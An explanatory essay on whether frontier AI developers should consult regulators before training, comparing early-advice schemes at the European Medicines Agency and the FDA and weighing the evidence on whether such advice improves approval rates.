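# Should AI developers consult regulators before training rather than after?

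## What consulting before training would mean

In early consultation, a developer discusses its plans with a regulator before taking the expensive step they describe. A company developing a medicine or medical device, for example, can ask whether the evidence it plans to collect would be good enough before it pays for a large trial. For developers of frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, the expensive step is training, which takes weeks or months on very large numbers of chips. Most of the rules for these models in December 2026 apply at release, when training is over. The question is whether developers should consult a regulator before training, while they can still change their plans.

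Timing matters because some faults are easy to fix on paper but very expensive to fix later. Suppose a company spends two years testing a new painkiller against a placebo, and the regulator then asks whether it works better than existing painkillers. The company can't answer that from its data, so it has to run another trial. *Scientific advice and protocol assistance*, a guide for companies from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gives two reasons for answering questions about trials early. Early advice heads off major objections to the design of the tests when the company later applies to sell the medicine, and it spares patients from taking part in studies that won't produce useful evidence.

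AI models can have faults of the same sort. If a developer's training data includes the questions it later uses to test the model, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. The developer can write new questions, but it cannot easily make the model forget the old ones. Dangerous knowledge raises a similar problem, because it is easier to leave a document out of the training data than to remove what a model has learnt from it.

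### How a medicine reaches patients

*The Drug Development Process*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), divides the life of a medicine into laboratory and animal testing, testing on people, review of the company's data, and safety monitoring once the public can use the product. A company needs permission before testing the drug on people and again before selling it. To start human trials, it sends the FDA its animal results and its trial plan. The agency has 30 days to review them, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a teaching resource from the University of Florida.

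The human trials usually start small and build up to the pivotal trial, the main trial on which the regulator bases its marketing decision. The company then files a marketing application. The FDA explains in *How do I go about getting a drug approved?* that the application covers, among other things, how the drug behaves in the body and how the company manufactures, processes and packages it. If the regulator finds the evidence persuasive, it grants marketing authorisation, which allows the company to sell the medicine.

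*Safe before sale* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls these points "approval gates" and stresses that the company carries the burden of proof at each one. As Biotility notes, companies can ask the FDA for help at any point in the process, without waiting for a gate.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Before training a frontier model, the developer decides how large it will be, how much computing power to use and what data to train it on, usually after trying out its ideas on much smaller models. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of data by predicting the next piece of each passage, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which staff can test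 while training continues.

Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour and skills. The developer may show the model examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In February 2026 the German news site heise online reported, in *AI Safety Report 2026*, that a large international group of scientists saw capability improvements increasingly coming from post-training.

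The developer then tests the model for useful skills, dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. This evaluation is less of a separate stage than a clinical trial is, because developers also test checkpoints during training. Staff start using the model inside the company, often to write code or do research, and the developer releases it to the public last.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes containing models in sealed-off computing environments during research, testing and closely monitoring them during internal use, and guarding against misuse at scale after release. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring to limit the damage if any one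 fails.

The two paths do not match exactly, because a pivotal trial tests a medicine that already exists, whereas a training run creates the model that the developer will later test. "Before training" is also ambiguous, because a developer can post-train the same pretrained model many times. OpenAI argued in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". That requirement would apply long after training had first begun. A consultation before training could therefore come before pretraining or before a large round of post-training, and the plans under discussion would be rather different.

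### What the developer would show the regulator

Two documents would do most of the work. A data plan is a statement of what the developer will train the model on, what it will filter out and what it will hold back for testing. Take an invented company, Larkfield, which is planning one training run for next spring. Its data plan might go like this:

> The model will train on public web pages, computer code, licensed books and scientific papers. An automatic filter will remove papers that explain how to make viruses more contagious, and biologists will read a random sample of 5,000 papers to see how many the filter missed. Larkfield will hold back 600 laboratory questions for testing and delete every training document that contains one.

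An evaluation plan is a statement, made before testing, of which tests the developer will run, how it will run them, and what results would count as acceptable. Larkfield worries that its model could help untrained people to do dangerous laboratory work, so its evaluation plan includes this:

> We will recruit 200 people with no laboratory experience and split them at random into two groups of 100. One group will use the model with its safeguards switched off, and the other will use an ordinary search engine. Everyone will write instructions for a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one, and graders will mark the instructions without knowing who had the model. If the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points or more, we will not release it until we have added stronger safeguards and tested them.

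The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies frontier models, runs studies of this kind. It gives AI to novices or computer science students and measures how much the AI helps them with potentially harmful tasks.

The European Medicines Agency publishes sample questions that companies might ask about a drug trial, and they fit Larkfield's plan with hardly any change. They include whether the participants are representative, whether the comparison group is appropriate and whether the study includes enough people. Larkfield's study would be too small. Suppose that 20 per cent of people can do the task with a search engine and 30 per cent can do it with the model. With 100 people in each group, results vary so much by chance that the study would detect this difference less than four times in ten, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 400 people in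 each group, it would detect the difference about nine times in ten. The smaller study would probably find no significant difference, which would seem reassuring but would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

Developers already write some thresholds down in advance, without any regulator. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the decision triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether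 its own model had crossed it. If it had submitted an evaluation plan to a regulator before training Astra, someone outside the company could have questioned the threshold.

Drug companies can often look up a guideline on how to run a trial, but AI developers have much less guidance available. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in early 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The European Medicines Agency lists a lack of detailed guidelines among the situations in which its advice is most useful, but that lack also leaves a regulator with less to base its advice on.

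### Four arrangements

People who say AI developers should talk to regulators earlier can mean at least four things: notification, non-binding advice, a binding agreement on a plan, or authorisation. Each binds the parties more tightly than the one before it, and Larkfield's training run would look different under each.

Under notification, Larkfield tells the regulator that the run will start in March and roughly how much computing power it will use. It might attach its two plans. An official who reads the evaluation plan may well notice that 100 people per group is too few, but the regulator does not have to reply, and Larkfield does not have to follow any advice it gets. The government does at least know about the run in advance.

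Under non-binding advice, Larkfield sends the regulator its plans and asks specific questions, such as whether 100 people in each group would be enough. The regulator replies that it would want 400. Larkfield may ignore this at its own risk, and the regulator may later change its mind. The European Medicines Agency's written answers to companies, called scientific advice, likewise bind neither side. Following the advice improves a company's chances of marketing authorisation but doesn't guarantee it. The agency advises only on plans. A company can ask whether its proposed trial is long enough, but the agency leaves the question of whether a finished trial's results support approval to the marketing application.

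A binding agreement adds promises on both sides. Larkfield commits to 400 people per group and to its virus filter. The regulator commits to accepting a study of that design as an adequate test, and may go back on this only on grounds named in the agreement, such as a new discovery that the test misses a serious danger. The two sides have agreed on the method, so if the model turns out to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, Larkfield has failed the test and the regulator has no further obligation to it. Larkfield can still train without an agreement, but then it won't have the regulator's promise.

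Authorisation takes that freedom away. Larkfield may not lawfully start the run until the regulator gives permission, and the regulator can refuse or impose conditions such as a stricter filter. If the regulator does not reply, the chips stay idle unless the law sets a deadline after which the developer may go ahead.

A single system can combine several of these. The FDA has to allow a drug's first human trials and later its sale, and it gives advice in between. For AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that regulators require developers to notify them of large training runs and to get approval before putting a model on the market. Training itself would not need approval under that scheme.

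Whether a developer must consult the regulator is also separate from whether it must follow the advice. A law could require Larkfield to ask for advice but leave it free to reject all of it.

### Testing bodies and regulators

So far Larkfield has been dealing with a regulator, a body that can require or forbid a company to do something. Some of the government bodies that know the most about frontier models have no such powers. They test models and report what they find, and they depend on developers to give them access.

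The AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of them. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, that it would not be responsible for decisions to release models, and that its evaluations would not aim to declare any system "safe". The institute also says that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

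AISI also has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They recount that in the autumn of 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or that anyone will act when the company and the public body disagree about a model's safety.

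The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. NIST describes any changes that follow as "voluntary product improvements". It has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still lists voluntary agreements and voluntary standards among the centre's tasks.

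If Larkfield asks AISI whether 400 people per group would be enough, it may get an excellent answer from staff who have run such studies. But AISI cannot assure Larkfield that the study will satisfy the government, because AISI makes no decisions about release. A drug company that asks the EMA for advice gets it from the people who may later have to assess its medicine, although the advice does not bind the agency.

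## How drug and device regulators give advice before an application

The European Medicines Agency received 647 requests for scientific advice in 2025 but only 105 applications to market a medicine, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. A company can ask about the same medicine several times, and many medicines fail before anyone applies to sell them. The agency received 133 requests about medicines for rare diseases. Requests about medicines in PRIME, its scheme for promising treatments where patients have no good alternative, rose from 42 in 2024 to 68 in 2025.

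### Scientific advice in Europe, step by step

Anyone developing a medicine for people, including a university or a company outside Europe, can ask EMA for advice at almost any stage, even after the medicine is on sale. The agency's *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) discourages requests shortly before a marketing application, because development work should be finished by then. A request normally covers one medicine for one disease. Questions can concern manufacturing, laboratory and animal tests, studies in people, statistics or the overall plan.

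The company writes its questions in a briefing document, using the agency's template. Under each question, it proposes an answer and gives its reasons. The company therefore has to commit to a plan first, which gives the experts something definite to accept or reject. Agency staff check the draft and send back questions that are unclear or outside the agency's remit. Newcomers can ask for a free preparatory meeting. The company files its draft about four weeks before the formal procedure starts, or eight weeks if it wants that meeting.

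The request then goes to the Scientific Advice Working Party, which has a chairperson and up to 36 experts and meets 11 times a year. Two of its members act as coordinators, and the company has no say in choosing them. According to the European Medicines Agency, each coordinator forms a team of assessors from national medicines agencies, which writes its own report on the company's questions. The working party can also bring in outside specialists, and it often consults patients.

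The coordinators deliver their reports by about day 20, and the working party discusses them around day 30. If it sees no need to talk to the company, the written reply goes out around day 40. If the experts disagree with the plan or with each other, or need more information, they send the company a list of issues and invite it to a meeting around day 60. The agency usually sets aside 90 minutes for this, including the experts' own briefing. The company can bring a substantially changed plan if it sends a summary two weeks before the meeting. The final letter follows around day 70. Including preparation, the process takes roughly two to four months.

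The agency's main committee for human medicines, which also gives its opinion on marketing applications, adopts the letter. A company can ask what an unclear passage means, but new data or a new argument normally requires a new request. The agency keeps the advice confidential during development. If the medicine reaches the market, the agency publishes a summary of the questions and the main advice, and states whether the company followed it.

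In its regulation on the agency's fees, the European Union (2024) set the fee for advice on human studies alone at €73,900. Advice that also covers manufacturing or animal tests costs €98,400, and advice on manufacturing alone or animal tests alone costs €51,900. By comparison, an application to market a medicine with a new active substance costs €865,200. About half of each advice fee goes to the national agencies that supply the coordinators. They received about €31.5 million for this work in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

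Small European companies get 90 per cent off the fee for EMA's advice, and pay nothing for advice on a designated rare-disease medicine. According to EMA's *Fees for human medicines*, the agency may also waive the marketing application fee for a small company that took its advice into account but failed to get marketing authorisation.

These discounts also show roughly what small companies ask about. The annual report lists how much the agency gave up on 191 requests from small companies in 2025, and the totals fit only one combination of the three prices. On that calculation, 81 requests fell in the top band, which mainly covers human studies combined with manufacturing or animal tests. Another 90 fell in the middle band, for human studies alone or for manufacturing and animal tests together. Only 20 were in the cheapest band, so most requests went beyond a single laboratory or manufacturing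 question.

### An asthma trial

Suppose that Norrvik, an invented small company, has a new tablet for asthma. Its briefing document includes this:

> Question 2: Does the agency agree with the design of our pivotal trial?
>
> Our position: The design is adequate. The primary endpoint will be the change over 12 weeks in how much air patients can blow out in one second. Patients will take either our tablet or a placebo, in addition to their usual inhalers. We will compare the average change in the two groups, adjusting for each patient's result at the start.

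The primary endpoint is the measurement that decides whether the trial has succeeded, and the comparator is what the other group takes, here a placebo added to normal treatment. The working party accepts the comparator and the statistics but objects to the endpoint, because patients might blow harder without having fewer of the severe attacks that put people in hospital. It wants Norrvik to follow patients for a year and count how many have a severe attack.

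That would make the trial much bigger. Norrvik expects the tablet to improve the breathing test by 100 millilitres on average, with a standard deviation of 300 millilitres between patients. A trial of about 380 patients would have a nine-in-ten chance of detecting that improvement. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of patients on placebo have a severe attack within a year, and that the tablet cuts this to 30 per cent. Norrvik would need about 950 patients to have the same chance of detecting that difference, and would have to follow them for four times as long.

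Norrvik could pay for the larger trial. Because the advice is not binding, it could also keep its original design and defend that design in the marketing application. The agency would then expect a good reason for not following the advice, and if the assessors were not persuaded, Norrvik might still have to run the larger trial.

At the discussion meeting, Norrvik suggests recruiting only people who had at least two severe attacks in the previous year. If 60 per cent of them would have another attack on placebo and the tablet again prevents a quarter of these, about 460 patients would be enough. The experts accept the idea, but warn that the results may not support selling the tablet to people with milder asthma. Norrvik must decide whether a cheaper trial is worth a smaller market. It has paid €7,390 for the advice, after the discount, and has not yet recruited any patients.

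### Questions the agency will not answer

The experts can suggest alternatives, as they did with Norrvik's endpoint, but they won't design a company's development programme. In its guidance, the EMA states that the company remains responsible for developing its product. Norrvik would therefore get no useful answer if it asked "what trial should we run?" without proposing one.

The agency advises only on plans, so it will discuss how a company intends to set quality limits for its tablets, but not whether its existing limits are acceptable. It also will not judge whether animal results are good enough to begin human trials, because that would require a full review of the data, which is a job for the national regulators who authorise trials.

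Once a trial is under way, a company may ask about the trial's design only if the design can still be changed without damaging the study. If part of the design is already fixed, the agency judges it when the company applies for marketing approval. If Norrvik had finished its 12-week trial before asking about the endpoint, it would have been too late to get advice.

### Meetings and written feedback at the FDA

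The FDA ties much of its advice on drugs to particular stages of development. Before a company files the Investigational New Drug application (IND) required to start human trials, it can request a pre-IND meeting. This typically covers the animal tests, the starting dose and who may take part in the trials. The next main meeting comes at the end of phase 2, when mid-sized trials have given some idea of the right dose and whether the drug works. The company and the agency discuss the pivotal trials at this meeting, so Norrvik would raise its endpoint then. A further meeting, shortly before the marketing application, covers what the application should contain and how the company should present its data.

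The FDA aims to hold pre-IND and pre-application meetings within 60 days of a request, and end-of-phase-2 meetings within 70. It agreed these goals with industry for the five years to September 2027. The company sends its questions and supporting papers beforehand. FDA staff send preliminary answers a few days before the meeting, and the agency issues official minutes within 30 days after it. The agency can also answer some requests in writing instead of meeting. It charges no separate fee for this advice.

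The FDA does not always keep to its timetable. The biotechnology trade group BIO (2026), citing the agency's performance report for 2024, says the FDA was meeting only 23 of its 32 goals for managing meetings and other procedures.

Makers of medical devices use the FDA's Q-Submission programme, mostly to make pre-submissions, which are free requests for feedback before a formal application. A company with a new blood-sugar sensor might ask whether testing it on 150 people for two weeks would show that it is accurate enough. It can ask for written feedback alone or for a meeting as well. The FDA aims to send its written feedback within 70 days, or five days before the meeting if that comes sooner. The company drafts the minutes of any meeting, and the FDA can correct them. As in Europe, companies are supposed to ask about planned tests, and the FDA generally leaves reviewing finished results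 until the formal application.

### Complaints about early FDA meetings

Pre-IND meetings have drawn particular criticism. In March 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA's work, gathered drug companies, research contractors, hospitals, patient groups and regulators to discuss how to speed up early trials. Their complaints appear in the foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026).

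The main complaint is that companies leave these meetings without knowing how much evidence is enough. Suppose one company proposes three animal studies and another proposes eight. If FDA staff comment on the details but don't say that three are enough, the first company may add more to be safe, and the second hears no objection and concludes that it needs all eight. Participants said that regulators rarely tell a company to submit less. The safety studies needed before a first human trial typically take 12 to 18 months, so unnecessary ones can be expensive, but a company may prefer them to the risk that the FDA stops its trial from starting.

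Some companies also reported that they had agreed with FDA staff at the pre-IND meeting on which patients could take part, then received materially different comments when they filed the IND. Participants disagreed about FDA reviewers' habit of commenting on later trials while reviewing the first one. Some found this useful. Others wanted only the comments needed for the first trial to go ahead safely, because additional comments sometimes make companies feel obliged to revise and resubmit their application, which restarts the 30-day review.

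The Reagan-Udall Foundation recommends that every pre-IND meeting end with a written statement of what the company must do before its first trial, what is optional but helpful, and what is unnecessary. This would address the three-or-eight problem, since the second company could learn that it may drop five of its studies. The foundation also recommends that the FDA treat agreement on specific points as a commitment and reopen those points only if it explains in writing what new knowledge has changed its view.

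Other proposals would make the exchanges more frequent or more focused. The FDA could try weekly discussions before and during its review. This is modelled on Australia, where companies discuss manufacturing, animal and clinical questions in turn with the ethics committees that review early trials. Companies could tick a box on their IND asking the FDA to comment only on the safety of the first trial. Developers of new kinds of treatment could get several documented meetings and a single contact person, under a scheme based on Europe's PRIME.

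The participants partly blamed companies, which often copy old applications and send in everything that might help. They suggested that the FDA publish checklists and give companies that follow them reasonable assurance that they have done enough.

The report is better evidence of what frustrates people in the industry than of how often these problems occur. BIO, whose members include many of the companies that use these meetings, paid for the event. Winckler (2026), testifying to Congress for the foundation, described its work as a faithful account of what stakeholders had said and did not argue for any specific legislation.

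The FDA does accept part of the criticism. In Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026), Karim Mikhail, acting head of the agency's centre for biological medicines, says the pre-IND process struggles with complex products such as gene therapies because they raise more questions, across more specialities, than it can handle. The FDA has designed an Expedited IND Pilot in response, and the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026) lists reform of pre-IND meetings among recent government initiatives. Weekly discussions would need a lot of staff time, though, and according to the foundation's report, the FDA's workforce has recently shrunk by about 20 per cent.

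## Whether companies that take advice succeed more often

Companies that follow the European Medicines Agency's scientific advice get their medicines approved about twice as often as companies that receive advice and don't follow it. But companies that ask for advice do hardly better than those that never ask. Both findings come from research by the agency's own staff, and they make it hard to tell how much the advice helps.

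### Company size and compliance, 2004 to 2007

Agency staff first looked at 188 marketing applications that had an outcome between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 (73 per cent) succeeded. They noted which companies had received advice on the primary endpoint, the comparator or the statistics of their pivotal trials, and judged in retrospect whether each had followed it. Regnström later presented the main results to small companies in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (2017).

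The study found no visible difference in success between companies that asked for advice and companies that did not. It measured success in odds, the number of approvals for each failure, and the odds for companies that asked were 0.96 times the odds for those that did not. Success did differ with whether companies followed the advice. Companies that complied won 38 approvals out of 39, companies that did not comply won 6 out of 20, and companies without such advice won 93 out of 129. Compared with companies without such advice, the odds were 14.7 times as high for companies that complied and 0.17 times as high for companies that did not. The 14.7 is very rough because only one complying company failed, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 111.

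Larger companies also had about three times the odds of approval. They asked for advice more often than small companies (in 46 per cent of cases, against 26 per cent) and were more likely to follow it when they got it (84 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent). When the researchers analysed size and compliance together, each still predicted success, so size alone does not explain why companies that complied did well. *Marketing authorisation of orphan medicines in Europe from 2000 to 2013* (2018) found the same two predictors among 157 medicines for rare diseases.

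### Corrected and uncorrected plans, 2008 to 2012

A second team from the agency tried to find stronger evidence of whether advice affects outcomes. In *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, Hofer, Jakobsson, Zafiropoulos and colleagues (2015) examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012, of which 143 had received relevant advice. For 118 of these, they could compare the trial design the company first showed the agency with the one it eventually used. The agency had found 79 of the original designs, about two-thirds, inadequate for judging the medicine's benefits and risks.

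| Original plan | What the company did | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Kept to it | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Deficient | Corrected it | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Deficient | Left it alone | 29 | 12 (41%) |

The remaining company changed an endpoint that the agency had accepted, and won approval anyway.

Companies that corrected a deficient plan did as well as companies whose plan was sound from the start, as one would expect if the advice had fixed the problem. Assessment took an average of 367 days for all the companies that complied and 428 days for those that did not. Both figures include the time the agency spent waiting for companies to answer its questions.

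Moran (2015), in *It pays to seek EMA advice, analysis shows; the earlier, the better*, reported that 78 per cent of products won approval when the company got advice before its pivotal trial, compared with 64 per cent when the trial was already under way. Only 28 products were in the late group, so the difference could easily be chance. Among companies that complied with the advice, those that asked late did no worse, with 16 of 18 succeeding compared with 59 of 70 that asked early. Most of the late failures were among the ten companies that did not comply, only two of which succeeded. Some of those ten may have learned of a fault too late to fix it.

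### Companies that never asked

The companies behind the 41 per cent figure had all asked for advice, received it and left a deficient plan unchanged. People sometimes mistake the figure for the success rate of companies that go without advice, as in a Pharmaceutical Executive article promoting early talks with regulators.

The correct success rate for companies that never asked for advice can be calculated from a table in the paper by Hofer and colleagues. Of all 232 applications, 168 succeeded. Of the 143 with relevant advice, 106 succeeded (74 per cent), which leaves 62 successes among the 89 without it (70 per cent). That gap is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 41 points between companies that complied with the advice (84 per cent) and those that didn't (43 per cent). With groups of this size, the true difference between asking and not asking could plausibly lie anywhere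 from 7 points in favour of not asking to 16 points in favour of asking.

Even the 4-point gap may overstate the benefit of advice. Approvals rose from 64 per cent of applications in 2008 to 80 per cent in 2012, and the share of applicants with advice rose from 59 to 70 per cent over the same years. Applicants with advice were therefore more likely to apply in a year with a high approval rate. Comparing applicants within the same year reduces the gap to between 2 and 3 points, and in 2008 and 2010 companies without advice were approved slightly more often.

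The same problem affects a claim about small companies. The news service Science|Business reported that their success rate rose from 49 per cent in 2007–2010 to 62 per cent in 2011–2014, while the share asking for advice rose from 40 to 64 per cent. The agency credited its support for small companies, but approvals had been rising for applicants in general.

*A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* (Garsen, Steenhof and Zwiers, 2021), a later study from outside the agency, found almost no gap. It covered 96 new cancer drugs on which the agency gave an opinion between 2010 and 2019. The opinion was positive for 16 of the 18 drugs without advice (89 per cent) and 69 of the 78 with it (88 per cent). Advice did not speed up the assessment either. Both drugs that failed without advice came from small companies, while five of the nine small companies with advice succeeded.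 These numbers are far too small to show that advice helps small companies, but Garsen and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, recommend that small companies seek it and follow it.

Companies that ask for advice may have harder cases, so these results do not prove that advice is useless. A company copying an established type of drug can look up what the regulator accepted before, while a company with something new has more reason to ask. Garsen and colleagues found that most of the cancer drugs without advice were not new in their class. If the companies that ask have riskier projects but succeed as often as the others, the advice may be helping them quite a lot.

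The comparison casts doubt on the 41-point gap, though. Companies that did not comply succeeded 43 per cent of the time, much less often than companies that never asked. A company that ignores a letter should do about as well as it would have without one, unless the written warning makes the later assessors stricter. Most likely, many of these companies were already in trouble.

### First-cycle approvals and development times at the FDA

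The American evidence also favours early meetings, but it is thinner. Booz Allen Hamilton (2006), a consultancy working for the FDA, studied 77 applications for new drugs to find out why some won approval in the first round of review and others needed another round. Among companies that had held an end-of-phase-2 meeting, 52 per cent won approval in the first round, compared with 29 per cent of those that had not.

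Excluding a few unusual types of application, these percentages represent 24 of 46 companies and 6 of 21. The consultants ran no statistical tests because the groups were small, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from nothing to nearly 50 points. Companies that had won FDA approval for an earlier drug also did better than newcomers (51 per cent to 30 per cent), and the consultants did not separate the effect of experience from the effect of the meeting. Of the drugs that were not approved in the first round, 18 won approval in a later one.

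Meetings held just before the application had a weaker link with success: 47 per cent of applications with such a meeting succeeded, against 33 per cent of those without. These meetings mostly dealt with the format of the application, and by then it was usually too late to run another trial. Even when the FDA and the company had identified an important problem before the application, 71 per cent of the applications still had it at the FDA's first decision. Booz Allen Hamilton suggested that some companies were unwilling to adopt the FDA's suggestions and that the FDA had not always made clear how serious a problem was.

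Anne Pariser, then an associate director in the FDA's Office of New Drugs, reported in 2013 that drugs approved from 2010 to 2012 had spent over three years less in clinical development, on average, if the company had held a pre-IND meeting. For rare-disease drugs, the difference was six years. Pharmaceutical Executive reports a smaller gap for 2008 to 2012, with a median of 6.4 years for 49 applications with a meeting and 8.3 years for 83 without. Medians are less affected than averages by a few very slow projects, which may explain some of the difference between the two gaps.

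One meeting seems unlikely to save three years. A drug that took 15 years to reach approval in 2011 began human trials in 1996. If pre-IND meetings were less common then, most of the slowest drugs would be in the group without a meeting, regardless of whether the meetings helped.

The kind of drug also affects development time. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) analysed 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. Development took about three years less for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on an early sign of benefit such as a fall in the amount of virus in the blood. It took about a year and a half longer for rare-disease drugs. Differences of that size could produce much of the pre-IND gap if companies with certain kinds of drug were more likely to hold the meeting. Pariser acknowledged that many factors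 affect development times, but her comparison adjusted for none of them.

### Strong companies and doomed programmes

Companies that follow advice can succeed much more often than those that don't, even if the advice has no effect. Suppose 50 well-resourced companies each have a 90 per cent chance of approval and 50 struggling ones each have a 40 per cent chance, whether or not they follow the advice. If 40 of the well-resourced companies and 10 of the struggling ones follow it, about 36 and 4 of them respectively will be approved, a rate of 80 per cent. Among the 50 that don't follow it, about 25 will be approved, or 50 per cent. The 30-point gap arises because the well-resourced companies were more likely to follow the advice.

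The invented compliance rates resemble those of large and small companies in the study of 2004 to 2007, and the invented success rates are also close to real ones. Garsen and colleagues found that, excluding drugs on the agency's fast track, 93 per cent of applications from medium-sized and large companies succeeded, compared with 40 per cent from small ones. The earlier study did adjust for size, but size is a crude measure of how well a company runs its trials, because two companies with 80 employees can differ greatly in money and experience.

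Hofer and colleagues found that the agency raised an average of 5.2 major objections to each application that had complied with its advice and 9.6 to each that had not. They judged compliance only on the endpoint, the comparator and the statistics, but well over half of the difference came from objections about manufacturing and laboratory or animal tests. Choosing a better endpoint would not have prevented those objections. Companies that ignored the clinical advice seem to have submitted weaker applications all round, perhaps because they also ignored advice on manufacturing or because they were short of money and staff.

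A company may also know something its regulator does not. Norrvik's scientists might privately suspect that the tablet helps patients blow harder but does not prevent severe asthma attacks, which would give the company a good reason to keep its 12-week breathing test and ignore the advice to count attacks. If the agency then rejected the tablet, the application would count as a failure caused by ignoring advice, even though a trial that counted attacks would probably have failed too.

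### Products that never reach an application

All of these studies start from marketing applications or approved drugs, so they leave out products that companies abandoned before applying. There could be many of these, since requests for advice far outnumber marketing applications.

Abandoned products can make advice look better than it is. Suppose that ten companies plan small asthma trials and that five of them would win approval. The agency asks all ten for a trial with 950 patients. Six cannot afford it and give up. The other four go ahead and three win approval. The success rate has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, but patients get three new medicines instead of five. The published success rate would be the same whether the advice had protected patients from two medicines that did not work or deprived them of two that did.

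The bias can also make early advice look less useful than it is. A company that drops a hopeless drug after one discouraging meeting may save itself years of work and spare patients a pointless trial. Studies of marketing applications don't measure that benefit.

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. The agency could offer free advice to a random half of a group of small companies and then follow every product, including those the companies abandon. The trial would take years, because the median drug in the study by Brown and colleagues spent 8.3 years in clinical development.

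### A better test of intensive advice

The nearest thing to such an experiment is a 2012 change in American law. It lets the FDA designate a drug as a "breakthrough therapy" if the drug treats a serious condition and early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. The company then gets intensive guidance from senior FDA staff on matters such as which patients to recruit and what to compare the drug with.

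Breakthrough drugs are unusually promising, so comparing them with ordinary drugs would be misleading. In *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022) instead looked for drugs from before the scheme that resembled 60 of them in features such as disease area, type of company and access to the FDA's other fast-track programmes. They matched drugs without the designation to earlier drugs in the same way, to see how development times were changing in general. They then compared the change in development times for breakthrough drugs with the change for the others.

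The designation cut the time drugs spent in late clinical development, from the start of the final trials to the marketing application, by 23 per cent, or about a year. Less experienced companies gained most in this period, as one would expect if they had more to learn from the FDA. The final version of the paper, which Chandra and colleagues published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in February 2026, gives the same overall estimate.

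Two checks support the idea that the guidance made the difference. The scheme was not meant to change how long the FDA took to review finished applications, and the designation had no detectable effect on that time. The researchers also found no similar speed-up for drugs on the FDA's older Fast Track programme, which offers many of the same advantages without the intensive guidance. In Stern (2024), by one of the same researchers, the time from the end-of-phase-2 meeting to approval was 30 per cent shorter for breakthrough drugs than for others that FDA experts had picked as similar.

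This is much stronger evidence than the raw figures on pre-IND meetings, but it has limits. The researchers found only 23 distinct earlier drugs to match with the 60 breakthrough drugs, and one of the four authors worked at the FDA. They also studied only approved drugs, so their results show that intensive advice can speed up successful projects, but not whether it makes success more likely. A single written reply or 90-minute meeting may also do less than repeated help from senior staff.

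### Approval and benefit to patients

In most of this research, success means approval by the body that gave the advice. Regnström explains that the European agency's advice reflects the standards its main committee will apply when the company seeks marketing authorisation. Companies that follow the advice should therefore win approval more often, almost by design. If the agency tells Norrvik to count severe asthma attacks, and later approves the tablet because it reduced them, the approval shows that the agency was consistent. If the tablet also damages the heart after five years and nobody thought to look, Norrvik still gets its approval. The success rates could not reveal that damage, or whether the agency approves too readily because it has grown close to the companies it advises.

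Approval still depends on more than following the advice, because a well-designed trial can show that a medicine doesn't work. Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice* that the marketing decision goes well beyond study design and weighs the medicine's actual benefits and risks. Of the 88 companies that complied in the study of 2008 to 2012, about one in seven failed anyway.

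A favourable opinion can also turn out to be wrong. The European Medicines Agency recommended approval of Vynfinit, a treatment for ovarian cancer. The company withdrew it before final authorisation because early data from an ongoing trial did not show a benefit to patients, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A study that counts favourable opinions as successes would include Vynfinit.

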